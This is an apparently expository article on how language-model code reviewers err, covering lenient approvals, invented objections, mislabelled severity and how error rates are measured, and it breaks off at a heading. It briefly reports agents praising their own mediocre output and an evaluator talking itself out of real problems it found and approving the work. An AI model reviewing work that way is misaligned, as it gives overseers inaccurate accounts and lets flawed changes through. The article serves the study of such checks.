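# Leniency, hallucinated objections and miscalibrated severity in language-model reviewers

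## What a model reviewer decides and how it goes wrong

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change joins the shared code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976 to today's pull request, a proposed change that colleagues discuss and then approve or reject on a site such as GitHub. It also cites a study of the Mozilla project, which found that 54% of human reviews missed bugs in commits that were later approved.

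A reviewer is a language model that judges work it did not produce and reports defects, gives a verdict, or does both. Coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, produce changes faster than people can check them, so developers often have a reviewer check the changes before they enter the shared code. Reviewers also check hardware designs, proofs, scientific papers and the citations in them.

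### What a reviewer receives and returns

Some reviewers are given only the code and a description of what it should do. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a plain-language requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, used a similar setup for hardware, giving the reviewer a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, but no simulator to run it on. The reviewer returned a verdict ("correct", "buggy" or an abstention), its confidence and a short reason.

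Other reviewers can also inspect the project and run code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the text of a reported issue, a command line, and the repository of Django, a web framework written in Python, with the candidate patch applied. The reviewer could open files and write and run tests. It could not see the official fix, the tests that decided whether the patch was right, or any message from the agent that wrote the patch. It had to return a verdict of pass or fail, feedback, and a list of findings. A finding is one defect that a reviewer says exists in the work. Under the prompt's rules, the reviewer was to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to put remarks on style or performance in the feedback. Another team could use different grounds for failing a patch,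 and the same review could then count as a mistake.

A deployed tool may report problems without giving a verdict. *Code Review*, a service from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sends several agents over a change and the code around it, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code actually behaves, and the service posts those that pass as comments on particular lines. Each comment has a severity label: "Important" for a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, or "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change did not introduce. The service neither approves nor blocks changes, but it publishes a machine-readable count of findings at each severity. A team can use this count to block merging automatically whenever there are any "Important" findings, in which case the severity label determines whether a change can be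 merged.

### The reviewer among other agents

The team of coding agents in *Agents that Matter* (2026) has a planner, a coder that alone can edit the solution, a tester that alone can run it, and a reviewer that can only read it and vote that it is final. The procedure in *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives the reviewer more power. A reviewer and a critic examine first the plan and then the code, and the main agent may not commit the code until all three agree. Each reviewer starts with no memory of its own, but receives the current plan or list of changed lines, the project's documents and the earlier reviews from the same loop. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compares the reviewer in such arrangements to the second engineer on a human team, who decides whether to ship a change as it is, edit it lightly or reject it.

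An engineer at Anthropic, who built a system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator for long coding jobs, found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre. Moving the judgement to a separate evaluator helped a lot, because it was far easier to make a stand-alone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. But the evaluator was still lenient in early runs, when it found real problems, argued itself out of them and approved the work. This is one engineer's account of a system under construction, with no count of how often this happened.

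Some of the remaining failures probably come from what author and reviewer share. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, concedes that a reviewer from the author's model family may miss the vulnerabilities that family tends to write, and that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human would speak up. A reviewer built on a different model helps only if its errors differ from the author's, and both will make the same mistake if they read the same out-of-date document. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring directly how much their errors overlap.

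Adding more reviewers does not guarantee a correct verdict either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned only to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a supposed security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Independence from the author also does not stop a reviewer from rejecting good work. The 12 models that Mahmud tested had written none of the circuits they reviewed, and they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

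### One change, four bad reviews

Suppose a company stores documents online, and the task reads: "Let administrators delete any document. Everyone else may delete only their own." Every document has an owner. Every user record has a field, `is_admin`, that holds either true or false. A coding agent submits this change, in which the line with a minus sign goes and the line with a plus sign replaces it:

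```diff
 def can_delete(user, doc):
-    return user.id == doc.owner_id
+    return user.id == doc.owner_id or user.is_admin is not None
```

The new condition tests whether `is_admin` has a value instead of whether it is true. The field has a value for every user, so anybody can now delete anybody's documents. The following four reviews of the change are all bad.

| Failure | What the reviewer writes | Verdict |
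|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | "Adds the administrator check that the task asks for. Looks good." | Accept |
| Hallucinated objection | "If a document has no owner, `doc.owner_id` will crash the page. Handle this before merging." | Reject |
| Nitpicks only | "`doc` is a vague name. `document` would be clearer." | Accept, with comments |
| Misjudged severity | "Minor: `is not None` also holds for users who aren't administrators. Could tidy this up some time." | Accept, with comments |

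A false acceptance is the approval of flawed work, and the review that says "looks good" is the plainest case of it.

The crash over a missing owner is a hallucinated objection, a finding that asserts a defect, requirement or failure that does not exist. It would fall under what Jin and Chen call an imagined runtime error, one of their categories for the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. Another category is the added requirement, where the model rejects code for breaking a rule that nobody stated. In this example, the reviewer is right to reject the change, but the agent will now add a guard for ownerless documents and leave the security hole open. Anyone who tallies verdicts will score the review as a success.

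Reviewers sometimes correctly call a circuit buggy without naming the real defect. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a reviewer had correctly called a circuit buggy. Two model judges assessed the explanations, a third settled their disagreements, and a human checked every explanation the judges marked false. In 94% of cases the reviewer had named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate of the 12 models, did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy circuits but correctly explaining only 41%.

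The comment about `doc` is a nitpick, a true but trivial finding that no one needs to act on. (Anthropic's "Nit" label is a little broader, since it covers minor issues worth fixing.) If a developer reads the comment and does nothing useful about it, researchers who study older code-analysis tools would call it an effective false positive, even though it is true. The larger problem is that the review looks like work but doesn't mention the hole. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. The model proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans but caught only 10% of the problems they had raised. These figures are a poor guide to current models, because ChatGPT-4 is several generations old and human reviewers don't find everything wrong with a change. They do show that a reviewer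 can suggest many changes and still miss most of what colleagues care about.

In the last review, the reviewer finds a real bug but gives it the wrong severity label (how serious the reviewer says a finding is). The bug lets any user delete any document, which is about as serious as a bug in this function can get. If a script blocks merges only on "Important" findings, a bug labeled "Minor" goes through just as if the reviewer had approved it.

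### Counting verdicts

The easiest way to compare reviewers is to count their verdicts. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed. It rejects 80 of the flawed changes and 90 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed work** | 80 (correct rejections) | 20 (false acceptances) | 100 |
| **Sound work** | 90 (false rejections) | 810 (correct acceptances) | 900 |
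| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming work that is flawed (here 100 in 1,000, or 10%). The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer approves (20 of 100, or 20%). The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that it rejects (90 of 900, or 10%). Each of these two error rates is calculated within a single row of the table, so neither depends on how much flawed work arrives.

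Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are right, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer catches, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Of the 830 changes the reviewer approves, 20 are flawed, or 2.4%.

So a reviewer that catches four in five flawed changes is still wrong more often than right when it objects. This is hard to see from overall accuracy. The reviewer gives the right verdict on 890 of the 1,000 changes, or 89%, while accepting every change unread would score 90%.

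Researchers also compute precision and recall over individual findings. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that are reported. A review can reach the right verdict with a worthless finding, as the one about the missing owner did, so scores for verdicts and findings can differ. Making a reviewer stricter, so that it needs less evidence of a defect before it objects, moves changes from the "accepts" column to the "rejects" column in both rows. Reducing both kinds of error together requires better discrimination, the ability to tell flawed work from sound work.

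### When flawed work is rare

Give the same reviewer a stream in which only 2% of changes are flawed. Of 1,000 changes, 20 are now flawed and 980 sound. The reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 and 98 of the 980, so 16 of its 114 rejections are right. Precision has dropped from 47% to 14%, and the reviewer is no worse than before. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *R* and false rejection rate *F*,

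precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When *b* is small, sound work so outnumbers flawed work that even a low false rejection rate can account for most rejections. For 47% of its rejections to be correct again at a 2% base rate with the same recall, this reviewer would have to cut its false rejection rate from 10% to about 1.8%. Only 4 of the 886 accepted changes are flawed, under half a percent, but that is mostly because 98% of the changes were already sound when their authors submitted them.

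*HALLMARK* (2026) found this collapse in models that check whether a paper's references are real. When 2% of references were invented, a rate it treats as realistic for a publication venue, the most precise model was right on one flag in 6 and the least precise on one in 39. Giving the models database searches raised the share of invented references they caught to 97–99%, compared with 82% for a cautious rule-based checker. With searches, they also flagged 43–48% of genuine references, compared with 5% for the rule-based checker, because they tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database failed to return it. At a 2% base rate, the formula shows that about one in four of the rule-based checker's flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the searching models' flags.

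The probability that an accepted patch is correct also depends on the base rate. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 of 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 83.3% are correct without any review, and 90.9% of the patches this reviewer accepts are correct. If half are wrong, the share of correct patches rises from 50% without review to 66.6% among those accepted. These figures may understate the reviewer's accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported issue may not require what the failing test checks, and accepting some of those could have been correct.

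### The same names for opposite errors

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive, and the original papers differ on this. Jin and Chen treat correct code as positive, so their false positive is a buggy program that the model accepted, and their false negative is a correct program that it rejected. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes a team of agents with built-in critics, reverses the terms, so a false positive is valid output that a critic wrongly rejected, and a false negative is an error that every critic missed.

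The abbreviation FAR is also ambiguous. Mahmud uses it for the false acceptance rate, the share of buggy circuits that a reviewer calls correct. In work on detection more generally, it often stands for the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that a detector flags as defective. Lower is better for both rates, but they measure opposite errors.

Even precision and recall can change meaning, depending on which cases count as positive. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), agents review warnings from a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, and false warnings count as positives. High recall there means that the agents recognised most of the false warnings, not that they found most of the vulnerabilities.

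From here on, false acceptance means approving flawed work and false rejection means rejecting sound work, including in studies that use other terms. Shen and colleagues, for instance, call them "false success" and "false alarm".

The denominator also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the probability that an output is both wrong and accepted from the probability that a wrong output is accepted. The 20 false acceptances in the worked example are 2% of all changes, 2.4% of accepted changes and 20% of flawed changes, and only the last is the false acceptance rate. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* reports a "false negative rate" of 7.9%, which is 41 sessions with an escaped error out of all 522 sessions. The false acceptance rate must be higher, unless every session contained an error. The paper gives no figure for false rejections because nobody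 had recorded whether the code was already correct when a critic sent it back.

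## Strictness and discrimination in theory

A reviewer that rejects more flawed changes than before may have become better at recognising flaws, or it may need less evidence before it objects. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, for example whether a listener can hear a faint tone. Green and Swets set it out in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

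### A graded impression and a cut-off

The theory assumes that a reviewer places each change on a scale from "nothing wrong" to "certainly broken", based on an overall impression, and rejects the change if it falls above a cut-off. Flawed changes fall higher on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The faulty `can_delete` function looks much like an ordinary permission check, so it may fall low on the scale, while a correct change written in an unusual style may fall higher. A cut-off low enough to catch the bug will then also reject the correct change.

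For a language model, the impression in signal detection theory is a tool for measuring performance. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to three small models answering factual questions, using the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the evidence. Cacioli does not claim that the models work this way internally.

Call the share of flawed changes that the reviewer rejects the hit rate, *H*. It equals one minus the false acceptance rate. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound changes it rejects, which is the false rejection rate under another name. If the impressions of flawed and sound work both follow normal distributions with the same spread, these two rates determine two further quantities:

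*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. The first quantity, *d′* (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression of flawed work and the average impression of sound work. A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell flawed work from sound work.

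The second quantity, the criterion *c*, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative *c* means a strict reviewer and a positive *c* a lenient one. Psychologists call a positive *c* "conservative", meaning cautious about reporting a signal. The term is confusing here. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* that a reviewer that is conservative about asserting errors is lenient toward the work. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the meaning of the number.

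### One reviewer at four cut-offs

The reviewer in the earlier worked example rejected 80% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, so its *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. If its discrimination stays the same, only its cut-off moves, and 10% of incoming changes are flawed, the results are as follows.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *c* | Precision | Accuracy | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
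| 42% | 1% | 1.26 | 82% | 93% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.22 | 47% | 89% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 20% | −0.22 | 33% | 81% | 0.70 |
| 96% | 35% | −0.69 | 23% | 68% | 0.61 |

Lowering a reviewer's cut-off for raising an objection catches more flaws but makes each objection less likely to be right, which is the tradeoff between precision and recall.

As the reviewer gets stricter, each extra catch also means rejecting more sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% catches 10 more flawed changes and rejects 90 more sound ones, or 9 for each extra catch. Raising it from 90% to 96% catches only 6 more flawed changes and rejects about 139 more sound ones, or about 23 for each extra catch. The remaining flawed changes look so much like sound ones that the reviewer has to reject many sound changes to catch them.

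A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over every possible cut-off. All four rows of the table lie on the same curve. A reviewer that guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a reviewer with a higher *d′* has a curve closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve summarises discrimination over all cut-offs. Under the assumptions above, it equals Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. Here it is 0.93, which means that a randomly chosen flawed change would give this reviewer a stronger impression than a randomly chosen sound one 93% of the time.

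A set of accept-or-reject verdicts gives only one point, which is not enough to trace a curve. If the reviewer also rates its confidence, say from 1 to 6, an evaluator can treat each step between ratings as a separate cut-off and get five points from the same reviews.

### Scores that depend on the cut-off

Youden's *J*, in the last column of the table, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the graph, it is the height of a point above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound work accepted. It equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it gives the same information on a different scale. At the 80% setting, balanced accuracy is 85%.

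Neither score depends on the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a "judge", a model that labels other models' outputs so that evaluators can compare how often each one misbehaves. If a share *b* of the outputs is bad, the judge flags a share *F* + *Jb* of all outputs. The measured difference between two models is therefore *J* times the true difference, so a judge with a low *J* hides most of it.

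Both scores do change with the cut-off. In the table, *J* ranges from 0.41 to 0.70 at the same *d′*, and it is highest (0.71) when the cut-off is at the midpoint. In one example from *Balanced Accuracy*, two judges were tested on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and flagged 15% of the acceptable items, while judge B caught 57% and flagged 8%. B scored higher on ordinary accuracy and on F1, which combines precision and recall, but A scored higher on balanced accuracy, with a *J* of 0.61 against 0.49. Their *d′* values are much closer, at about 1.76 and 1.60. If B used A's cut-off, its *J* would rise to about 0.57, so roughly two thirds of the gap comes from B's cut-off. A is still the better choice if the judges can't be adjusted. If they can, most of the gap can be fixed, and the rest may be chance because the set has only 83 violations.

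Ordinary accuracy depends on the cut-off and the mix of items. At a 10% base rate, the most lenient row of the table is the most accurate, at 93%. On a test set in which 70% of the changes are flawed, its accuracy drops to 59%, while the strictest row scores 87%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on a model that judges damage to buildings, warns that on a benchmark with many dangerous buildings, readiness to call a building unsafe can raise accuracy without improving discrimination, or even while reducing it. Reviewers with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of error. The 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were all between 93% and 98% accurate, yet on items where the designs nearly agreed, some erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones.

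### Telling a stricter reviewer from a better one

Suppose a team changes its reviewer's prompt and asks developers to check whatever the reviewer rejects. The share of rejections that are right rises from 47% to 82%, and complaints about false alarms stop. The reviewer may only have moved from the second row of the table to the first, in which case it now misses 58 of every 100 flawed changes, up from 20. Nobody sees these misses, because developers check only what the reviewer rejects.

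Testing only on flawed work misleads in the other direction. If the team plants 100 bugs and the share caught rises from 80% to 96%, the reviewer looks much better, but it may now be rejecting 35% of sound changes. To separate strictness from discrimination, a test has to include both sound and flawed items, and the evaluator has to know which are which.

Testing on both genuine and invented references separates strictness from discrimination. In the results given earlier, the models with database searches caught more of the invented references than the rule-based checker did, but they also flagged far more of the genuine ones. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.6 for the checker and between 1.9 and 2.5 for the searching models. The models were far stricter than the checker but, by this measure, no better at telling real references from invented ones.

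The distinction also affects the remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they grow more reluctant to report faults. A remedy for reluctance would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about model reviewers, that poor discrimination calls for a more capable model and a badly placed cut-off calls for recalibration. In its experiment, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% while *d′* did not fall and *c* moved toward rejection.

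Finding no change in *d′* does not show that discrimination stayed the same. Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that when an evaluator tests sound and flawed items separately, the standard error of a change in *d′* is exactly twice that of a change in *c*. A test can therefore detect a shift in the cut-off but miss an equally large change in discrimination. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls for an equivalence test, with the margin fixed in advance, before anyone claims that a stricter prompt left discrimination unchanged.

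Small samples make this worse. In the Django tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort wrongly rejected only two patches, and its *d′* was about 1.65. One wrong rejection would have given 1.97, and three would have given 1.44. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% gives no finite *d′*, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

### What can raise discrimination

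Raising *d′* means reducing the overlap between a reviewer's impressions of sound work and its impressions of flawed work. In principle, any additional evidence about whether the work is correct can do this.

More context can improve discrimination by strengthening valid objections and removing mistaken ones. If a reviewer of `can_delete` opens the definition of a user record, it will find that `is_admin` always has a value, which strengthens the evidence against the flawed line. If it also finds that every document must have an owner, it no longer has reason to object to sound code because a missing owner might cause a crash. Extra information helps only if the reviewer weighs it properly. The models with database searches had more information, but they treated a failed lookup in one database as proof that the item was invented.

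A reviewer can confirm a suspected flaw by running the code, for example with a test in which an ordinary user deletes someone else's document. *T1* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a generator produces right and wrong answers equally often and a verifier picks one of several. It proves that the verifier picks a right answer more often if a tool makes it better at recognising wrong answers and no worse at recognising right ones. In practice, a tool can make a reviewer worse at recognising right answers, because the reviewer may write a test for an unstated requirement and then reject sound code for failing it.

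More reasoning lets a reviewer follow the logic of a change and check its own objections. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two models reason before judging solutions to mathematics problems, the rate of false alarms on correct solutions fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other. They conclude that reasoning made the models much better auditors. The fall in false alarms alone would not establish that, since models that simply became more reluctant to object would also raise fewer false alarms.

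Repeated reviews can help by averaging out chance variation. If *n* reviews have equal discrimination and the variation in their impressions has a correlation of *r*, their average has

*d′ₙ* = *d′* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

Four independent reviews would double a *d′* of 2.12. If the reviews have a correlation of 0.5, four of them raise it only to about 2.7, and adding more cannot raise it above 3.0. Much of the variation is probably shared, because a subtle bug is hard to spot on every reading, and this limits how much a large panel can add. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that verification improves with repeated evaluation, finer scores, and judging separate criteria one at a time.

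Reviewers can search strictly for problems and then judge the flagged items more carefully. Radiologists adopted this method after learning that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different cut-offs for calling an image positive. They first examined every image with a low cut-off, then re-examined the positive ones with a high one. Anthropic's review service similarly has a separate checking step. Such a step improves discrimination more when it finds new evidence than when it just repeats the first impression.

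### Where the theory fits badly

The assumption of equal spread is doubtful. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested, with the evidence for correct answers varying more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were answering trivia questions, so the result may not carry over to reviewers. But flawed work could easily vary more than sound work, since some bugs are obvious and others are very hard to see.

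Suppose the spread for sound work is 0.6 times that for flawed work, a ratio within the range Cacioli estimated. A reviewer that catches 80% of flaws at a 10% false-alarm rate then has an apparent *d′* of 2.12. If the same reviewer becomes more lenient and its false-alarm rate falls to 1%, its apparent *d′* rises to 2.54. If it becomes stricter and the rate rises to 35%, its apparent *d′* falls to 1.76. Its discrimination is the same in all three cases, but anyone using the standard formula would conclude that strictness had made it worse. The area under a measured ROC curve avoids this error, but a single pair of rates is not enough to tell whether the spreads are unequal.

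The theory also treats a change of prompt as moving the cut-off along a fixed scale. Jin and Chen caution that a prompt asking for explanations and fixes may signal that best practice or performance counts too. A slow but correct function would then look worse than before, while a fast one would not. A single measure of strictness can't describe this change in what the reviewer counts as a flaw. Cacioli tried to make models more cautious through the system prompt, but this lowered their sensitivity and barely moved the cut-off.

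Finally, a hit counts as a hit whatever reason the reviewer gives, even the imaginary missing owner in `can_delete`. This hardly mattered in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because 98% of the correct rejections named the real violation. But it matters a great deal for a reviewer like Llama 3.3 70B, which often flagged a buggy circuit without naming the real defect. Its *d′* would reflect discrimination that is of little use to whoever has to fix the circuit.

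### Findings and whole changes

A verdict applies to a whole change, but a review is usually a list of findings. A reviewer can be modelled as applying a cut-off to each finding, so that it reports a suspected defect only if the impression of a defect is strong enough. Raising that cut-off usually increases precision over findings and lowers recall, much as it does for verdicts.

The other measures are harder to apply to a reviewer's findings. A false-alarm rate needs a count of sound items, which here would be all the non-existent defects that the reviewer rightly did not report, and nobody can count those. Without a false-alarm rate, there is no *d′*, ROC curve or balanced accuracy. Precision, recall and F1 can still be calculated because they don't use that count. But precision and F1 depend on how many defects the code contains, so a reviewer will usually score lower on both when the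 code is cleaner, even if its recall stays the same.

Precision and recall over findings do not determine the item-level rates. For example, suppose that of 100 changes, 80 are sound, 15 have one defect each and 5 have three each, for a total of 30 defects. A reviewer that reports 60 findings, 21 of them real, has 35% precision and 70% recall. Suppose also that the 39 false findings are all on sound changes and that any finding causes a rejection. The false rejection rate is then 10% if the false findings fall on only 8 changes, but 49% if each falls on a different change. The hit rate could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, because the 21 real findings might cover as few as 11 of the 20 flawed changes or all of them.

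If a single finding is enough for rejection, a reviewer also tends to wrongly reject long changes more often than short ones. If it has a 1% chance of inventing a defect at each place it inspects, independently of the others, it will wrongly reject about 10% of sound changes with 10 such places and 39% of those with 50.

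## How it is decided whether a flagged issue is real

To calculate an error rate, someone has to know which changes are flawed. That was easy for `can_delete` because the example began with a known bug. In a study or a working pipeline, someone has to decide whether each finding is real, which is called adjudication. The adjudicator's mistakes carry over into every error rate based on those rulings.

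It is fairly easy to decide whether a finding matches a defect already on a list, and models mostly agree with people about it. When a finding matches nothing on the list, deciding whether it is real is much harder, and experts often disagree.

### Lists of known defects

Many benchmarks use the comments that human reviewers left on a pull request as their list of real defects. These comments are rarely false. For *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which studies reviews of the files that instruct coding agents, two people checked 1,987 comments against the code and documentation and confirmed that only 25 were wrong.

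The bigger problem is that human reviewers leave out many real issues. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) began with 391 issues from the original reviews of 200 pull requests. Eighty engineers then checked 2,145 comments from six models and confirmed 1,114 more issues. A reviewer that reported all 1,505 issues and nothing false would have a precision of 26% against the original list.

Even the longer list has gaps. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, point out that a list extended by models cannot test reviewers on bugs that models fail to find. They also object that human comments include nitpicks that authors accepted for social reasons, so a reviewer can lose recall by leaving out trivia. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, report that each new expert pass over the same 50 pull requests found real issues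 that the previous pass had missed, with no sign of an end. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision, because a comment that matches nothing on its list may still be right, so it does not measure hallucinated objections.

An evaluator who plants bugs knows where they are. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a model to insert 150 errors into 30 pieces of work. It counted any finding that matched none of the 150 as false, even if the finding correctly described an error that was already there. Planted bugs may also be too easy to find. A small edit often leaves a bug that is visible from the surrounding lines, and Yang and colleagues found that reviewers do worse on bugs that require reasoning about distant code. Recall is therefore probably higher on planted bugs than on natural ones.

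Evaluators can also trace bugs that developers fixed later back to the pull requests that introduced them. Yang and colleagues took the lines that each fix changed, found which commits had last edited them, and attributed the bug to the pull request responsible for most of those lines. This attribution is wrong when that pull request only reorganised the code. A model checked 1,168 pairs of fix and suspected cause and kept 736. The finished benchmark also includes bugs that reviewers caught before merging. In a hand check of 40 of its tasks, 37 were valid.

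Such a list contains only the bugs that somebody found, so Yang and colleagues report recall but not precision. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. A model might find an error that the author never noticed, so they treat their measured precision as a lower bound. They also built a smaller set from referees' reports on AI-written proofs, leaving out one system's error-filled proofs and every proof on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 of 39 proofs, only three of them correct. False findings are easier to count on this set, but it is probably easier than real refereeing because it excludes the disputed proofs.

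### Running the code

Running the code can settle many questions without relying on anyone's opinion. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) takes its ground truth from the interpreter that runs the code. But a test can only detect the failures it checks for, and it can also require something the task never mentioned. The tests may have done so for 32 of the 55 "wrong" Django patches described earlier.

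Tests written by models can also be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a study that filtered such tests by consensus and checked the remaining ones against a correct implementation. Between 84% and 91% were valid. The other 9% to 16% would fail correct code or otherwise mislead.

### Experts, model judges and authors

Evaluators ask experts when no list or test can settle whether an issue is real. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), two engineers and a technical director sorted 60 comments from a GPT-5.2 reviewer into three groups. A "bug hit" identified the known defect in the pull request, a "valid suggestion" was constructive but about something else, and the rest were "noise". Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments, compared with about 33% if they had picked labels at random. The paper's agreement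 figures imply that all three experts agreed on 29 of the 60 comments.

In one of the comments, the reviewer warned that a change to Django used syntax that fails on Python versions older than 2.7. This is true, but it matters only if the project still supports those versions. The comment's label was "noise", but someone who thought the old versions still mattered could reasonably have chosen "valid suggestion".

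Panels can also fail to reach a ruling. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), which looks for mismatches between documents and code, reviewers judged 15 findings real and 7 false by majority vote, and tied on the other 2. Precision is 63% if the ties count as false and 71% if they count as real.

Model judges are faster, and they do well when they only have to match findings to a list. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of three models, which agreed closely with human labels on 40 samples (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Judges do much worse without a list. Pereira and colleagues gave three judges the same comments from a GPT-5-mini reviewer, and the judges called 37%, 75% and 95% of them useful. The judges differed much less on how many of the known defects the reviewer had found, with estimates from 21% to 26%.

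Another way is to check whether the author of the change acts on a comment. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for two companies that sell review tools, did this for *CodeReviewBench* and also asked experts to judge 150 of the comments. Across 11 tools, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.69. An author who ignores a comment may have judged it wrong or never read it, and more than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review.

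### What this means for published precision

Adjudication errors make reviewers look more alike than they are. Suppose an adjudicator rules correctly on 85% of real findings and 85% of false ones. A reviewer with a true precision of 90% will score 78%, while one with a true precision of 50% will still score 50%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. A judge with a low Youden's *J* shrinks the measured differences between models for the same reason.

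Adjudication errors that mostly go one way bias the measured precision. An incomplete list of real issues makes it too low, and a judge that accepts anything plausible makes it too high. A precision of 40% in one paper and 75% in another could therefore come from equally good reviewers. Comparisons are more reliable when the same adjudicator is used for every reviewer. The three judges in *CR-Bench-v2* disagreed widely about how useful a reviewer was, but they mostly agreed about which of two versions was better.

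### From a finding to a failing test

A working pipeline has no list of known defects to check findings against, so it has to judge each one before the coding agent acts on it. The easiest first step is to ask the reviewer for a concrete input that makes the code fail, along with the correct result, the result the reviewer predicts the code will give, and the sentence in the task that shows which result is correct. For the real bug in `can_delete`, the input is an ordinary user and someone else's document. According to the task, the function should refuse the deletion, but the reviewer predicts that it will allow it. A complaint that the code "looks fragile" comes with no such input. Some real defects, such as failures that depend on timing, have none either, so a missing input is a reason to investigate further, not to dismiss the finding.

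Next, the pipeline can turn the input into a test and run it:

```python
def test_user_cannot_delete_someone_elses_document():
    user = User(id=1, is_admin=False)
    doc = Document(owner_id=2)
    assert not can_delete(user, doc)
```

A test that fails on the new code but passes on the old code shows that the change caused the behaviour. If the test fails on both, the defect existed before the change.

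The same procedure refutes the hallucinated objection that a document without an owner will crash the page. Python can compare a user's number with an empty owner field without an error. The real bug is that the function returns `True`, which lets an ordinary user delete the document. An adjudicator that checks only for a crash will dismiss the finding and miss this bug, even though the returned `True` is evidence of it.

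Reviewers seldom run code unless a pipeline requires it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best model ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

A failing test proves how the code behaves, but not that the behaviour is wrong, because whoever wrote the test chose the expected result. A test for an invented requirement, such as a log entry for every deletion, will fail on sound code and look like proof of a defect.

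### What a failed reproduction proves

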